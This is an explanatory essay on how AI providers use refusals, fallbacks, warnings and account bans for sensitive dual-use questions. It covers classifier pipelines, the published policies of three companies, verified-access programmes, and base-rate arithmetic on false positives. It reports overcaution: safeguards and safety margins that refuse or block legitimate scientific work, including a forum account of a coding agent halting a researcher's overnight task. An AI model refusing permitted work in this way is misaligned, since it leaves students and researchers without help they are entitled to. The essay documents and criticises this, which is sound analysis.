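# Account bans and single refusals as responses to sensitive questions put to AI systems

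## What a refusal does and what a ban does

People ask AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about almost everything, including toxins, pathogens, explosives and hacking. Many who ask about these subjects are students, nurses, novelists or security staff, but a few may want to hurt someone. The company that runs the system (the provider) often cannot tell from one message which kind of person is asking. When a message looks dangerous, the provider has two main responses. It can have the system refuse all or part of the request, which lets the user keep the account, or it can ban the user by closing the account permanently.

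Both refusals and bans can result from false positives, in which the provider flags or sanctions a legitimate request or user by mistake. These are hard to avoid because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison.

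A pharmacology student might ask an AI system how botulinum toxin blocks nerve signals. Any pharmacology textbook has the answer. The toxin stops nerve endings from releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that tells a muscle to contract. This is why it causes paralysis, and why doctors inject tiny amounts of it to relax muscles. The explanation doesn't help anyone make the toxin or use it on somebody.

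### From a partial answer to a closed account

A refusal can be partial. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a polite refusal that offers alternatives, and a partial answer that gives the general explanation but leaves out the operational detail. The paper compares two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated the model that could give partial answers about as safe as the one trained to comply or refuse (0.90 against 0.87). They found it more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

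A provider can also soften a refusal with a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Sanctions more severe than this affect the user's account.

| Response | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| Partial answer | The operational detail |
| Fallback | The stronger model's answer to that request |
| Full refusal | Any answer to that request |
| Warning | Nothing yet; the user receives a notice |
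| Suspension | The account, for a time |
| Termination (a ban) | The account, permanently |

The order is approximate. A warning ranks above a refusal because it concerns the account and may precede a loss of access, but it takes nothing away immediately, and many users would mind it less.

Some measures fall between refusal and suspension, letting the user keep the account but making the system refuse more requests. Under Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, then lift them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk.

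### The path from a message to a sanction

The model itself makes the first judgement about the student's question. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Claude should weigh the benefits of an answer against its possible harms. One factor is how probable harm is, given the plausible reasons for asking. People might plausibly ask how botulinum toxin works because of an exam, a cosmetic appointment or a news story. As Yuan and colleagues explain, OpenAI's policy focuses instead on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Under either approach, the student should get a full answer.

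OpenAI changed its training because guessing at intent had worked badly. Its earlier model o3 gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

The model runs alongside a classifier, an automated system that scores a message or conversation and flags it when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation touches a sensitive field. If it does, as a question about a toxin probably would, a slower reasoning model sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI restricts help with improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, for example. An explanation of what the toxin does to a nerve is very different, so it should pass.

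At Anthropic, the result would have depended on the date. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then one of its most capable models, with almost all biology questions blocked, so the student would very probably have received an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026 the company narrowed the classifier to let through more educational questions, while still stopping dual-use requests in toxicology. The student's question is both educational and toxicological, so the classifier might still have stopped it. Anthropic also keeps a deliberate safety margin, in which the classifier stops requests that are very likely harmless. It accepted these false positives because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

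According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a student who encounters a fallback sees a notice explaining the switch and a label showing which model answered, and can edit the message and try again. The cause may still puzzle the student, because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. An attached lecture handout could trigger a fallback that the typed question would not.

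According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blocked answer triggers automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed. Accounts that pass certain risk thresholds may then receive a deeper automated review and in some cases a manual one, based on a variety of signals from the account's behaviour. For dual-use activity, OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. A single question about nerve signals shows neither. But if a student asks about toxins throughout exam week and a classifier wrongly flags some of the questions, the student's record will look worse than any one message in it.

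Finally, the provider chooses a sanction. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warning, suspension and termination. OpenAI also lists milder options, such as extra monitoring or the loss of advanced biology and cybersecurity capabilities. It may also invite the user to apply for verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked. In biology, verified access is for organisations, so a student working alone is not eligible.

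### Five differences

A refusal applies to a single request, while a ban applies to an account, which doesn't always correspond to one person. For example, a company may build an app on OpenAI's models and send all its customers' questions through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that such companies attach a stable code to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one individual without blocking the rest.

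Refusals and bans also differ in timing. A refusal comes before the dangerous text reaches the user, or partway through; OpenAI can pause an answer mid-stream while a second check determines whether it can continue. A ban comes after the system has already answered or refused the questions that led to it. Closing the account does not take back any answers, so a ban directly prevents only what the person would have asked next.

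A user loses more from a ban than from a refusal. After a refusal, the student is missing one paragraph and can open the textbook. There may also be a small charge, because Anthropic bills for some biology requests that its classifiers stop before any output. After a ban, the student also loses help with statistics homework, job applications and everything else unrelated to toxins. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can still log in to delete their account or export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can export.

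A user can get past a mistaken refusal in seconds by clarifying the question or looking elsewhere, but must appeal to correct a mistaken ban. The student would have to log in with the banned account, fill out a form and wait for a reply, and Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than normal. Not every block can be reversed. OpenAI, for example, currently cannot unblock an individual customer's code after blocking it on its programming interface.

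A provider can refuse a request knowing only the conversation, but to ban someone for a pattern of requests, it needs a stable identity and a record of what that person has asked. Such records have drawbacks for innocent users too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, reports that all users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and that some evaluators withheld confidential test questions for that reason. Refusals and bans now differ less in the information they use, because providers have begun to consider account history in refusals as well. Anthropic is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards, which could in principle spare a long-standing user some false positives.

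### The case for each sanction

A refusal withholds dangerous text at the moment when withholding it matters, and a mistaken refusal does little harm to an innocent user. A provider can therefore reasonably refuse on fairly weak suspicion. Under its safety margin, for example, Anthropic refuses some requests that it considers almost certainly benign. Closing accounts over those requests would be very hard to defend.

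The argument for bans starts with the fact that a user can split a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over days, so that no single message reveals it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to look for this, using software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account. The company's example is an automated influence operation, where any one post may be innocuous but the volume reveals the operation. *Risky Business*, a report by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI's finding that turning a biological agent into a weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. That leaves time to notice and intervene.

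Bans are useful mainly because no system refuses every harmful request. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra without its outer layers of monitoring, the model responded safely to 97 percent of dual-use biology prompts. A person with unlimited tries will eventually get an unsafe response, and a ban limits the tries from that account. It may also deter people who value their account and know they could lose it. Both effects are smaller if the person can open another account or switch to another model. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

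### Sensitive but publicly available

How much a refusal or a ban prevents depends on counterfactual uplift, which is what a person can do with the AI system beyond what the best other source would have allowed. Answering the student's question would provide practically none. The subject is sensitive because the toxin is lethal, but anyone can find the facts in a library or, within moments, through a search engine.

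Information assembled from public facts can still be harmful. An AI system can pick out the twelve relevant pages from ten thousand, explain them again at the reader's level, and work out why an experiment failed, none of which a textbook does. OpenAI tests the last ability with questions about laboratory procedures that scientists with doctorates wrote from their own practice and that are not available online. Each question describes a failed result, and the model must find the error. GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent, compared with 36 percent for the 80th percentile among 12 experts. This result shows that a model can supply something that published facts lack, although answering written questions is not the same as guiding a novice through real work.

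So the kind of help requested is what matters for sanctions, and the topic is a poor guide to it. Yuan and colleagues make this distinction for crime in general. GPT-5 is allowed to give a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft, but not highly actionable or targeted support. By the same distinction, explaining how botulinum toxin works is permitted, but helping someone produce it is not.

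For questions on the permitted side, a refusal prevents almost nothing, since the asker can read the same thing elsewhere. A ban could still prevent something, but only if the question is a sign that the person will make worse requests later. A textbook question is very weak evidence of that, while an openly stated plan is strong evidence. OpenAI's policy treats such a plan that way. When a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

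## What providers' published rules say

Providers close accounts under rules that users have accepted, so the risk of a ban for someone who asks about a toxin depends first on how those rules are worded. A usage policy lists prohibited uses, the terms of service set out when the company may end the contract, and help articles explain the sanctions. The terms can incorporate the usage policy, as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do, so that a user who breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

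OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all introduced new versions of their policies or terms within a month of each other in late 2026. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

### What users may not do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the longest list. It prohibits users from developing, producing, designing or testing weapons, explosives or dangerous materials, and also from acquiring or planning to use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are all things a person does with the answers. The list does not include asking how something works, so a student who asks how botulinum toxin causes paralysis breaks none of these rules. Other parts of the policy prohibit certain requests themselves, such as soliciting methods of suicide or requesting sexual content.

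The equivalent rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is a single line prohibiting "weapons development, procurement, or use". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits developing biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The student has not broken either rule.

The rules on hacking differ more. Anthropic prohibits finding or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission, but exempts security research that has permission. OpenAI prohibits breaching other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". SpaceXSI simply lists "hacking", between espionage and fraud, as an example of illegal, harmful or abusive activity. A penetration tester, whose job is to attack a client's systems to find weak points, would probably be safe under all three policies, though only Anthropic's explicitly exempts such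 work.

All three companies also prohibit getting around their safeguards, and this may be the riskier rule for an innocent user. The easiest way to deal with a mistaken refusal is to reword the question, but someone who does this five times until it goes through can look a lot like someone trying to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass content restrictions among its reasons for sending a warning. Anthropic's rule applies only to people who bypass a restriction intentionally, which should protect users who reword a question in good faith, if anyone looks closely enough to tell. SpaceXSI prohibits "adversarial prompting" except by testers it has authorised. None of the three policies defines when rewording a question becomes circumvention.

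OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty, and Anthropic prohibits submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. A student who hands in a toxicology essay that ChatGPT wrote has broken a rule far more clearly than one who asked ChatGPT about a toxin.

### From a blocked answer to a closed account

OpenAI publishes the most detail on what happens after a violation. According to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, it typically warns the user or blocks the answer. It may also stop the user from sharing the conversation. It bans accounts for "egregious behavior", and only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

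OpenAI's help article on account sanctions, updated in November 2026, describes how they escalate. A warning may come with a restriction, and if the violations continue, OpenAI may restrict the account further or close it. OpenAI has separate guidance for suspensions over violence and over child safety. Its examples of grounds for permanent closure include child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment, fraud and circumventing security controls.

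OpenAI may send a warning for "some policy violations" and give the user a deadline to fix the problem, which leaves it free to close an account at once for others. It doesn't publish a list of which violations lead to a warning. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) names the factors OpenAI considers, including the severity of the violation, earlier violations and legal requirements. A user can infer that a first, minor offence will probably bring a warning, but not which offences count as minor.

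Under Anthropic's shorter rule, if the company suspects a user of violating its policy, it may warn the user, throttle access (restrict how fast or how much the user can use the service), or limit, suspend or terminate access. These options run roughly from mild to severe, but Anthropic can start with any of them. It does promise a warning before suspension in one narrower setting, which concerns illegal content and unfounded complaints.

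Under the same policy, encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which helps users who are refused by mistake. If every block counted against the account, Anthropic's safety margin in biology would eventually lead to biologists being banned. The words "by itself" still allow a long run of blocks to be treated as evidence of a violation.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) give the company the most freedom. It can suspend or terminate access at any time, without notice, if it decides "at our sole discretion" that a user broke the rules or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Another clause lets it end access for any reason, or for none where the law permits. Neither the terms nor the usage policy includes a warning stage, although the policy's phrase "up to suspension or termination" implies that milder action is possible. The user gets no refund unless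 the law requires one. Some terms differ for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a warning come first? | No, though some violations may bring one | No, a warning is one option among several | No, the company may act without notice |
| Does a person review the case? | Yes for flags about possible violence; otherwise possibly | No commitment in the usage policy | Staff may review a user's activity when investigating misuse |
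| Does the user learn the reason? | Usually, through the notice | No commitment in the usage policy | No commitment in the terms |
| What about other accounts? | OpenAI may ban them too | A banned user may not open or borrow one | A removed user may not return |

OpenAI's entries in the table need some qualification because its documents differ slightly on human review. OpenAI says that trained staff assess, in context, every account or conversation flagged for possible violence. In its general description of enforcement, it says only that its team "may review flagged content". The first statement probably applies only to possible violence, so a flagged question about a toxin with no hint of violence would fall under the second.

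OpenAI's documents also differ on whether users will be told why their accounts were closed. The help article refers them to their notice for the reason, but elsewhere OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". All three companies accept appeals, but a user who doesn't know which conversation led to the ban has little to say in one.

Sanctions can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's ban-evasion rule prohibits both opening a new account after a ban and letting a banned person use an existing one. A flatmate who lends a wrongly banned student a laptop already logged in to Claude therefore breaks the rule too. The problem is larger for businesses, because Anthropic's policy applies to companies and to the customers of products built on Claude, and the enforcement clause does not limit a sanction to the individual at fault. OpenAI asks people who appeal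 to supply their organisation's ID, if they have one, as well as their own. It also advises app makers to label each customer's requests, which makes most sense if OpenAI might otherwise have to block the whole app.

### Sensitive topics and zero tolerance

Of the three companies, OpenAI makes the most direct statement about sensitive subjects. In its help article, OpenAI writes that discussing one "does not, by itself," mean that the company will permanently close the user's account. The outcome depends on the circumstances and the applicable policies.

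The statement is recent. It does not appear in the equivalent article from July 2026, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, or in the June article on deactivated accounts. In June OpenAI listed "Violence and self-harm" among the common violations that could lead to deactivation, though violence is a subject that historians of war crimes routinely discuss. The November article instead uses "facilitating violence", which describes an act. The newer wording is an improvement for novelists, historians and students.

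The reassurance covers only permanent closure, so OpenAI could still warn or suspend someone over a sensitive conversation without contradicting it.

OpenAI sets out a much stricter approach in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. The company declares a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in committing violence. Once it determines that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban that user's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones.

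As written, the two positions are compatible, because users are allowed to discuss violence but not to get help committing it. Under the April statement, ChatGPT should answer, at least in part, neutral questions about violence that users ask for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons.

OpenAI acts when it detects that someone is trying to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence", and the word "potentially" makes this much broader. Automated systems flag possible cases, and human reviewers then look at the conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time. They assess whether the activity breaks the rules and whether it suggests that the user may carry out violence. The second judgement is a prediction about the user, and a conversation could support it without containing any request that the model should have refused.

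OpenAI has a good reason to look at patterns, since someone can spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking messages. But a novelist's research also builds up over weeks and may include weapons, targets and escape routes. OpenAI describes the line between benign and harmful use as subtle.

A zero-tolerance policy fixes the penalty but doesn't make reviewers' judgements more accurate. When a reviewer correctly identifies a would-be attacker, an immediate ban is clearly better than a warning, which would prompt the person to be more careful. But if the reviewer mistakes a thriller plot for a real plan, the policy leaves little room for a milder response that would have limited the harm.

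Extending a ban to a user's other accounts closes the easiest way around a correct ban, but someone banned by mistake could lose a work account as well as a personal one. OpenAI also has to work out which accounts belong to the same user, and it might mistake two people who share a computer for one. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

### Anthropic's update of late 2026

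Anthropic's revised usage policy, published in October, drew some press attention for an unusual new rule. The News International's *Can you get banned for insulting Claude?* (2026) reports that the policy now covers repeated and needless cruelty towards the company's AI models. Users may still criticise Claude as harshly as they like when it gets something wrong. The newspaper expected Claude to end cruel conversations and noted that the new wording did not explicitly mention bans, but warned readers not to treat this as a promise. That caution was justified because Anthropic's enforcement clause applies to every rule in the policy, which means the company could close an account for breaking this one too.

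The changes to the enforcement clause got less attention but are more relevant here. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists the new version's effective date as 12 November 2026. According to its automated summary, Anthropic expanded its list of possible actions, which previously ranged from throttling to termination, to include warning users and limiting their access.

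The condition for acting also changed. The text in force in April, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". The current text begins "If we suspect that you may have violated" it. Suspicion requires much less than the established violation that "learn" implies, and a single flag from a classifier could arguably be enough.

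These changes help innocent users in one way and hurt them in another. Anthropic's policy now includes gentler options, but it also lets the company act earlier, on suspicion. Sending a warning on suspicion seems reasonable, since it would only briefly alarm a legitimate user. Terminating an account on suspicion is much harder to defend, yet the same sentence in the policy permits it.

Under the old policy, Anthropic could also block or modify outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which implied that a user whose request was blocked had broken the rules. The current text no longer implies this, which matches the company's existing practice of blocking requests it believes to be innocent.

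Anthropic's discretion is now broader than OpenAI's but narrower than SpaceXSI's. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so a user can at least argue about whether the belief was reasonable. Anthropic needs only a suspicion, and SpaceXSI can act at its sole discretion, which is almost no limit.

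Companies have practical reasons to write rules this way. They can't foresee every kind of misuse, and if they published a precise threshold, malicious users would know exactly how far they could go. But this also leaves legitimate users uncertain. A toxicologist, for example, could read all three companies' rules carefully and still not know how many flagged questions are too many.

### Verified access as a third course

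OpenAI and Anthropic can offer some users verified access instead of refusing their requests or banning them. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security writer Graham Helton compares Anthropic's version to the checks that banks run on customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity before opening an account, works out what activity is normal for that customer, and examines risky customers more closely.

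These checks use evidence from outside the conversation, such as a user's employer or professional record. This evidence can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning serious harm when even a better classifier might not.

#### Biology at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for vetted organisations that want to use the company's mainline models. OpenAI has a separate route for access to GPT-Rosalind, which it reserves for frontier life sciences research. The person applying must have a verifiable identity, be affiliated with the organisation and have the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission.

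The approved uses include drug, vaccine and diagnostic development, public health, genomics, laboratory support and biosafety. Scientific education under an institution's supervision is also approved, so a pharmacology student could in principle benefit through a university that had joined.

The contract that comes with access lists safeguards for the organisation to confirm, including channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for overseeing the access. The organisation has to notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms. OpenAI may suspend or end the access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

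OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a limited programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The models may give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still block anything associated with turning an agent into a weapon or with other acute risks. OpenAI also continues to monitor for abuse.

#### Biology and cybersecurity at Anthropic

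Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos version goes to vetted organisations. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through the Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic's test results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards affect an ordinary scientist. On a benchmark in which the model carries out scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap is small, but it is an average, so a virologist might run into the safeguards every day even if a physicist never notices them.

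The cybersecurity programme has the most detailed rules of any covered here. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current version, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
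| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for that | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | None |

Everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known problems doesn't require Defense Access. Individuals who apply need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says independent researchers, bug bounty hunters (who look for flaws in return for rewards) and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply this way.

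The requirements become much stricter after that. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply public information about its services and recent evidence of client work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

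Activities prohibited in every tier include mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request made with a stated malicious intent. Approval for cybersecurity work does not extend to biology. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still have some permitted work refused while it improves its filters.

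Verified access comes with closer supervision. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, though some large customers are exempt. By default, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags. This is a firmer commitment to human review than anything in the general usage policy, so verified users may be better protected against a purely automated mistake. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw programme access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it can penalise a member without suspending the account. A rejected applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

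### Who is left out

Free users cannot join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. A cybersecurity student with no security work to describe yet would probably struggle to get in even with a paid plan. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several reasons an organisation can fail that have little to do with its conduct, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them where the organisation operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

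In biology, the distinction between organisations and individuals has caused open resentment. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, contains complaints from people who describe themselves as working scientists. The person who started the thread had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight on a research task before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice about biological risk, with an invitation to apply for trusted access. The user then asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice.

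A virologist in Taiwan could not take up the invitation because applying requires an institutional account. The university has no budget for one, so the virologist pays for a personal account. One of the blocked questions was whether acidity inside a cell changes while a virus multiplies in it. Another researcher could not get a finished manuscript proofread. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, whose department pays for a personal subscription, estimated that the restrictions affected half of the work.

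Several of them argued that it is unfair for scientists at rich institutions to get the better tool while those at small laboratories or in poorer countries, who may need the help more, get refusals. As a remedy, the doctoral student suggested that OpenAI verify individuals once a year through a background check, transcripts or grant records, publications and a questionnaire.

A forum thread attracts people with grievances, and nobody has checked who these people are or what they typed, so the thread can't show how common the problem is. However, the complaint about eligibility matches OpenAI's documents, which limit the programme to organisations.

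OpenAI says the vetting is meant to separate "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. It calls its approach to dual-use cases conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic says it restricts Mythos because the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity could help someone create dangerous weapons or cyberattacks.

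Neither company explains in these documents why an individual biologist could not qualify, but most of the conditions in OpenAI's contract concern supervision, which suggests a reason. An institution can investigate a researcher, cut off their access and report a problem within a day, while a doctoral student who signs up alone cannot supervise themselves in this way. The student's proposal would establish that an applicant is an immunologist but would do less to establish their intentions, and controls on insiders are meant to catch trained scientists with bad intentions.

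That is a decent argument for denying individuals the most detailed laboratory help, but a less convincing one for offering them nothing. Anthropic already verifies individuals for the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI could create a similar tier in biology with modest extra permissions. The argument also doesn't justify the blocks described in the thread, because proofreading a manuscript or asking about acidity in a cell should rarely require credentials. If the accounts in the thread are accurate, those researchers mainly needed a classifier that made fewer mistakes, and they were invited to apply for trusted access even though they weren't eligible.

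All of this comes from the companies' own documents, whose key sentences rely on the word "may". OpenAI's "very limited set of circumstances" could mean a few hundred banned accounts a year or many thousands. SpaceXSI could have sweeping powers and seldom use them, while a company with milder wording could close accounts every day based on a classifier's score. The pharmacology student has broken no weapons rule at any of the three companies, but the wording doesn't show whether a reviewer or a piece of software would agree.

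## How small error rates add up

A classifier that correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent users can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if the people it is meant to catch are very rare, as would-be poisoners presumably are among the users of a popular chatbot.

### One flag

Suppose an AI system has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A classifier checks every account. It catches 90 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others (the false-positive rate per user).

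The classifier then flags 900 malicious users. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,000, or about 100,000 people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who really are malicious, is:

900 / (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9 percent

A provider that banned everyone on this list would ban about 111 innocent people for each malicious one.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence later. It multiplies the starting odds that a user is malicious, here 1 to 99,999, by the strength of the evidence. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a malicious user as an innocent one (90 percent against 0.1 percent), so the odds become 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the user is still almost certainly innocent.

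Forgetting the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect network intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-alarm rates had barely improved since then. Most machine-learning detectors still had a rate of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. The imaginary classifier above is as good as those exceptions, but at 1 in 100 its precision would fall to about 0.09 percent.

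The same problem affects tests on people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical lie detector more accurate than real ones are likely to be. If an agency used it on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed would be innocent. If the police used it on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty. The council concluded that the proportion of guilty people in the group tested matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

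The base rate also depends on which offence the provider is looking for. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a system for finding abusive accounts of all kinds, which made up about 5 percent of the total. At that base rate, the imaginary classifier would be right about 98 percent of the people it flagged. Accounts linked to child sexual abuse are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so the paper's system would do much worse at finding them. A provider whose software works well against spam therefore can't assume that similar software will work against would-be poisoners.

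### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a person reviews every flagged account and confirms 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves 810 malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones, so precision rises to about 14 percent, but six out of seven confirmed users are still innocent. The reviewer also clears 90 malicious users, in addition to the 100 that the classifier missed.

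These results all depend on the guess that there are 1,000 malicious users. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-assisted fraud and impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true rate is rarely known. The table does this for the same imaginary classifier and reviewer.

| Malicious users per 100 million | Precision of the flag alone | Precision after review | Innocent users confirmed for each malicious one |
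|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 14% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 47% | 94% | 0.06 |

So a provider could ban people very accurately or very inaccurately with exactly the same procedure, depending on a number that it doesn't know.

The reviewer's 5 percent error rate is also optimistic unless the reviewer sees more than the classifier did. A reviewer who sees only the suspicious message may well make the same mistake as the classifier, but probably won't if they can also see that the user has spent three months on a pharmacology degree.

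Reviewing about 101,000 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take roughly 16,800 hours, or nine people working full time for a year. A company with 100 million users can afford that, though the work would multiply if the classifier produced a new list every month. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that looks for malicious computer commands, recommends accepting more false alarms and having human analysts sort through them, because tuning the software to raise fewer would risk missing real attacks.

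Police and prosecutors already do this kind of sorting for images of child sexual abuse. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, 852 (20.3 percent) of the referrals that Irish police received from an American clearing house were actual abuse material. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes a different kind of error in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where automated detection flagged real abuse material but implicated the wrong people. Hijackers had taken over their social media accounts and posted the material. In 2024 prosecutors read and dropped about 2,300 of these cases because the account holders were innocent. The same could happen to someone whose AI account is stolen or shared.

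The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* disputes how serious a problem false positives are. It points out that speed cameras and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that society handles these with procedures that protect innocent people. It adds that PhotoDNA, an image-scanning tool, did not produce the flood of false accusations that critics predicted.

The point about procedures is good, since a false flag may do the user no harm if a reviewer dismisses it. The comparison with PhotoDNA is weaker. PhotoDNA looks for copies of images already on a list, so, as Wilde explains, its errors can be measured against known material. There is no such list of sinister questions about toxins. A provider has to judge what a stranger intends, and it may never learn whether it was right.

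### Many messages

So far the classifier has judged each user once, but in practice it checks many messages from each user. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 (0.05 percent) of an ordinary user's legitimate messages. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 legitimate messages has about a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995^1,000).

A provider can protect such users with a strike rule, under which it acts only after several flags. Their chance of three or more false flags is about 1.4 percent. But if a toxicologist also sends 1,000 messages, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them because of their subject, the toxicologist can expect about ten false flags.

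| False flags needed for a sanction | Ordinary user's chance of a sanction | Toxicologist's chance of a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 97% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 54% |

Strike rules protect ordinary users but not specialists. Even for ordinary users, three strikes may be too few, since if false flags give 1.4 percent of 100 million people three strikes, that is 1.4 million people. Old strikes also need to expire, because after 6,000 messages an ordinary user is more likely than not to have collected three false flags.

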